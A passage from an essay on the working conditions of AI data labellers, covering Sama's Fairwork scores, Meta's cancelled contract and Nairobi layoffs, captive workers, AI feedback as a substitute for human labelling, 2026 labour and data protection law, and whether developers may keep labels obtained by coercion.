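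| Dependence | Independent complaints and unions | The poverty or permit rules that make the job hard to leave |
| Harm | Clinical care | Whatever made the worker ill |

A paid trial helps a recruit most before he resigns from his old job or moves abroad. But he cannot know from three days of sample passages how he will feel after six months, so he also needs a way to stop later.

Letting people stop harmful work need not cost much. If a junior labeller on Sama's project for OpenAI had spent one hour of each nine-hour shift on harmless work at full pay, her take-home pay per hour of harmful labelling would have risen from $1.44 to $1.62. The extra 18 cents is about 1.4% of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid. But this would not help a migrant who wants to quit altogether and would lose her residence permit if she did.

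Higher pay can make workers more dependent on the job. Paying the unemployed woman $5.75 an hour instead of $2 would be fairer, but she would have much more to lose by arguing with whoever checks her labels. A firm that raises pay but keeps contracts short could therefore end up with more conformity bias.

Clinical care has a similar weakness. A labeller who suspects that her therapist talks to her manager may hide her symptoms until her contract is renewed. She needs a therapist who does not report to the firm, and treatment that continues after she leaves.

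### Fairwork's second assessment of Sama

Sama is a rare case in which outsiders returned to check on a labelling firm that had promised such changes. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In 2023 Sama started at zero and reached five after making 24 changes or commitments. In 2025 it scored three, although it made or promised 22 more.

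The lower score does not mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its earlier commitments, and this time it gave no points for promises that had not yet led to concrete improvements. Sama also refused Fairwork access to its sites and would not allow a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, other contacts and a public call. People with grievances may therefore be over-represented. Sama had stopped moderating content in March 2023, so the score covers its other annotation work.

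Sama earned its three points for paying at least the minimum wage, providing safe working conditions and offering decent contracts. It agreed to count wellness sessions and compulsory meetings as paid time, and it added mental illness to its workplace illness policy. It also rewrote a consent form for personal data, which had suggested that refusing might affect a worker's employment. Its lowest monthly salary in Kenya rose by 2.3%, to about $238. Fairwork still did not accept this as a living wage, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants.

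Sama made much less progress on reducing workers' dependence. It gave nobody a permanent contract, and workers between contracts waited "on the bench" without wages. Some told Fairwork that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Sama promised to keep workers' complaints out of decisions about renewing contracts, but it had not yet put the safeguard into practice. It also adopted a policy on the right to join a union, but did not recognise any independent workers' body. According to one worker, managers answered requests for better pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." Workers could quit, but this did not resolve the complaint for those with no savings.

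One of the reforms could also backfire. Sama began setting daily targets automatically from each team's average performance, so that managers could not invent them. If people speed up because they fear missing the target, the average rises, and so does the next target.

Fairwork finalised Sama's score in October 2025. The following February, Sama's labellers told two Swedish newspapers that they were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reported that the labellers could not refuse the work without risking their jobs. Fairwork may still have been right to award the point for safe conditions, since it judged Sama's policies on the evidence it had. But a labeller's risk depends largely on what the next client sends, which an assessor who looks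 at a company every two years will often miss. Assessing each contract that involves disturbing material would be more informative.

### Workers' demands and developers' standards

The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group, is campaigning for better pay, mental health care and benefits, and for an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day, then work a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI and the exploitation of Kenyan workers*.

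The demand about non-disclosure agreements is relevant to several of the defects. A labeller who is forbidden to describe her job cannot warn the next applicant or compare her treatment with that of workers elsewhere. Clients have a legitimate interest in protecting the people who appear in the footage, but an agreement could forbid workers to identify anyone they see and still let them say what kind of material they handle, for how long, and what they are paid.

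Developers' own standards focus on pay and worker support. According to the Associated Press (2026), Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their markets and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. But a firm can beat the going rate for labelling in a poor city and still pay very little. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, links the growth of outsourced data work to high youth unemployment and weak regulation. These conditions, which the supplier did not create, keep the going rate low.

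Neither of Meta's two requirements gives a worker the right to refuse a text or to complain to someone outside the company. A developer could add both rights to its contracts and let workers, as well as the developer, enforce them. It would also have to pay the supplier enough to comply. Fairwork now runs a certification scheme for companies that write its standards into their supplier agreements and accept a follow-up audit a year or two later.

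### What happened when Meta left

Meta then ended the contract, as campaigners often ask companies to do when a supplier falls short. On 16 April 2026, Sama gave 1,108 people in Nairobi, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce, six days' notice of redundancy.

The companies disagree about why. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards but would not say which ones, and Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had talked to journalists. HapaKenya (2026) mentions speculation that Meta wanted to distance itself from a place under scrutiny, since Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses. None of these explanations has been proved.

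Whatever the motive, the workers stopped seeing the footage and lost their wages on the same day. Nothing in the reports suggests that Meta stopped needing the footage labelled, so other people may be watching it now. Labellers at other firms also saw colleagues speak to the press in February and lose their jobs by the end of April. This will discourage complaints even if Meta's decision had nothing to do with the publicity.

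Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported on 9 November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. In its letter to creditors, Sama blamed the lawsuits, though losing such a large client probably hurt it too.

The Canadian firm Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 when its contract to moderate content for Meta ended. The main unions did not save the jobs, but they negotiated a redundancy package before the cuts. A smaller union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, alleging that they were retaliation. More than half of the affected workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

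A developer could promise such terms at the start. Paying all 1,108 Nairobi workers three months of Sama's lowest Kenyan salary would cost about $790,000. If Meta had set that sum aside when it signed the contract, it could have left a supplier it distrusted without making the workers bear the whole cost.

### Whether to bar prisoners and other captive workers

Most of these remedies fail in a prison. Staff who promise not to punish a refusal also decide who gets visits, and a prisoner may have to hand his complaint to the people he is complaining about. Unions are seldom an answer, and in 1977 the US Supreme Court let prisons restrict the activities of a prisoners' union. This is a good argument for barring harmful-content labelling from prisons altogether. An inspector can check whether prisoners are labelling descriptions of rape much more easily than whether each was free to refuse.

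A ban on hiring people who are unable to leave would also give developers more reason to make the work bearable, because workers who are free to quit will do so if it isn't.

The main objection to excluding prisoners and refugees is that it takes away their income and voice. They often want the work, and they know things other labellers don't. Someone who has lived in a camp may recognise a threat that an outsider would read as a joke. A filter built without such people might also delete refugees' own accounts of violence.

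A prison can answer the objection about income by offering harmless labelling or other work at the same pay, as the Finnish prisons could. A developer can answer much of the objection about voice by hiring former prisoners and refugees who have settled elsewhere. It could also ask for people's knowledge without making them read abuse all day. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news about violence against women in several languages and discussed their judgments together. Many of the participants came from a network that already worked on the subject, and one of the researchers had spent over ten years monitoring Uruguayan press reports of women killed in such violence.

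The workshop organisers had to limit how much context the group considered and settle for a working agreement, which they call "tactical consensus". They also offered different depths of discussion, because taking part could be emotionally heavy, and they struggled to reward people's labour without reducing the relationship to a transaction. The method would be far too slow for labelling millions of texts, but it suits the earlier job of deciding what a guideline should say, where a few well-informed people can affect every later label.

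The case for barring students whose school would withhold a diploma is also strong, because the school can assign them something else. The case is weaker for migrants whose permits depend on an employer, because a bar would punish them for a rule they did not make, and they might lose the right to stay. A developer could instead require the supplier to release any worker who asks to move, keep paying her while she looks for a new sponsor, and pay for her journey home if she wants to leave. If the law does not allow transfers, or the supplier will not agree, the developer should keep harmful content away from those workers.

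### Replacing people with AI feedback

The other way to spare captive workers is to have AI models read the harmful text instead of people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to a short list of principles. A model then chose the less harmful of two answers, and those choices replaced human preference data on harmlessness.

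People still chose the principles and supplied the preference data on helpfulness. They also had to think up 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, about 23% of the total, while a model generated the other 140,335.

Later projects have relied on AI models even more. In the project that used three models, people judged only the 38% of conversations on which the models disagreed. This removed most of the reading, but each remaining labeller may still read as much as before. If a firm automates 90% of its labelling and dismisses 90% of its labellers, those who remain still spend a full shift on abusive texts, and they now get the hardest ones. To protect those workers, the firm would also have to shorten their exposure.

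Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, also depends on human judgment. A model can produce 10,000 invented threats without anyone collecting real ones, but somebody still has to check that they resemble what people actually send and decide whether borderline examples count as threats. If developers leave that decision to a model, they rely on judgments it learned from people, some of whom may have worked under pressure.

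AI feedback reduces harm because fewer people have to read disturbing texts, but it does little about workers' dependence on this work, since those it replaces lose their wages. Developers can best justify it for material that hurts people most and needs the least new human judgment, such as near-copies of texts that people have already labelled.

### What the law covers in 2026

Labour law on platform work is changing, but much of it will not reach the workers most at risk. In June 2025 the ILO's members agreed to negotiate a binding convention on platform work and put it on the agenda of their June 2026 conference. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them and bind only countries that ratify, so even a convention adopted on schedule could not have bound anyone by December 2026. The European Union's platform work directive presumes that a worker is an employee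 if the facts show that a platform controls her work, but it covers only work done in the EU. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Sama's labellers in Nairobi already had ordinary employment contracts, so they needed other protections.

Fairwork reported in 2025 that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that might limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and that 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it.

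From 14 December 2027, the EU will ban the sale of products made with forced labour, wherever the work took place. The regulation uses the ILO's definition of forced labour and covers work at any stage of a product's supply chain. It does not say whether a dataset is a product. Its definition of a product refers to things that are extracted, harvested, produced or manufactured, and much of the enforcement relies on customs officers, which suits physical goods better than a file of labels. A regulator might have a better argument for applying the ban if a model trained on the data were built into a physical product such as a phone or a robot.

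Even then, the remedy would be awkward. Under the regulation's preamble, if forced labour went into one part of a car, the maker need only replace that part, but if it went into the tomatoes in a sauce, the maker must dispose of all the sauce. Labels in a trained model are more like the tomatoes, because a developer can delete a dataset but usually cannot remove the labels' influence from the model without retraining it.

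Data protection law already applies to labellers in Europe, and a privacy group is using it to challenge a large platform. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which runs the Outlier platform, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints allege that Scale AI tracks workers with advertising tools, subjects them to repeated biometric identity checks and ignores their requests for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale AI denies the claims and says that workers agree to its practices, and no regulator has ruled yet.

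noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* describes the identity check as something workers are forced to go through to earn money. Scale AI's own documents also sit uneasily with its defence. As Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, points out, the company's notice on screen monitoring says that it does not rely on consent under European law. It relies instead on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. A worker may refuse the monitoring and stay on the platform, but she cannot then do paid sessions on projects that require it.

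This choice makes legal sense because European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and regulators generally doubt that workers can give it freely to whoever pays them. The law is stricter here than most of the philosophical accounts, because it treats dependence alone as a reason for doubt.

On some projects, monitoring software captures the worker's screen about once a minute, and an automated alert can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay. Scale AI says this prevents fraud and protects clients. The monitoring may also affect the labels, because workers who do not know what triggers an alert may avoid unusual answers. If the complaints succeed, workers in Europe could get less surveillance and access to their own records. They would not get higher pay or less disturbing texts, and the complaints would probably not help labellers in Kenya.

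### Whether developers may use labels obtained by coercion

Suppose a developer learns that one of its suppliers held migrants' passports while they labelled 50,000 violent threats. The labels are already in its training data. Doctors have argued about a similar question since the Second World War, which is whether researchers should use data from Nazi experiments on prisoners.

Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist, argued in *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966) that journals should not publish data from unethical experiments, even if the data are valuable. He compared this to courts refusing evidence that police obtained illegally. In 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency kept data from Nazi phosgene gas experiments out of an agency report after scientists on his staff objected. Defenders of using such data reply that the victims have already suffered and that ignoring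 the results helps nobody.

That reply is more convincing when applied to a scientist who finds old records than to the developer, because the scientist had no part in the experiments, while the developer ordered the labels, paid for them and could have asked how the supplier treated its workers. If the developer keeps the benefit and owes the workers nothing, it becomes complicit in what the supplier did, even if it knew nothing at the time.

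Beecher's comparison with the courts is about incentives. If developers may keep coerced labels, they benefit from coercion. A strict duty to delete the labels would remove that benefit, but it would also discourage developers from investigating, since they could lose their datasets if they found coercion. The duty would therefore work only alongside a duty to check suppliers. American regulators have some experience with deletion orders. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

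Coercion can also make data unreliable. In 1990, the surgeon Robert Berger examined the records of the Nazi freezing experiments and found them too inconsistent and incomplete to have any scientific value. Coerced labels may be more reliable than those records, particularly on questions with checkable answers. The developer could check these labels by having free workers relabel a sample of the same texts. It should trust the migrants' value judgments and preference data much less.

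Deleting the whole dataset and replacing the labels would expose another group of people to the same material, a problem that medical researchers did not face in the same form when they discarded old records. At 70 passages a shift, the figure Sama gave for its OpenAI work, relabelling 50,000 threats would take about 714 shifts. It makes more sense to keep the checkable labels that pass the test, delete the value judgments and use AI models where they can do the relabelling well.

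The developer should also ask the workers whether to delete their labels, since, unlike most victims of the Nazi experiments, they are still alive. Some may want the labels deleted, while others may prefer that their months of misery at least helped to build something that protects people, provided that someone pays them properly and treats those who became ill. Deleting the labels would not by itself provide that pay or treatment.

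The developer should pay if the supplier cannot. Sama's liquidation makes this a practical problem for the workers already suing it, including the 30 former moderators whose claim Muthoni reported. If they win, they will probably have to compete with Sama's other creditors for its remaining assets, unless the courts also hold Meta liable.
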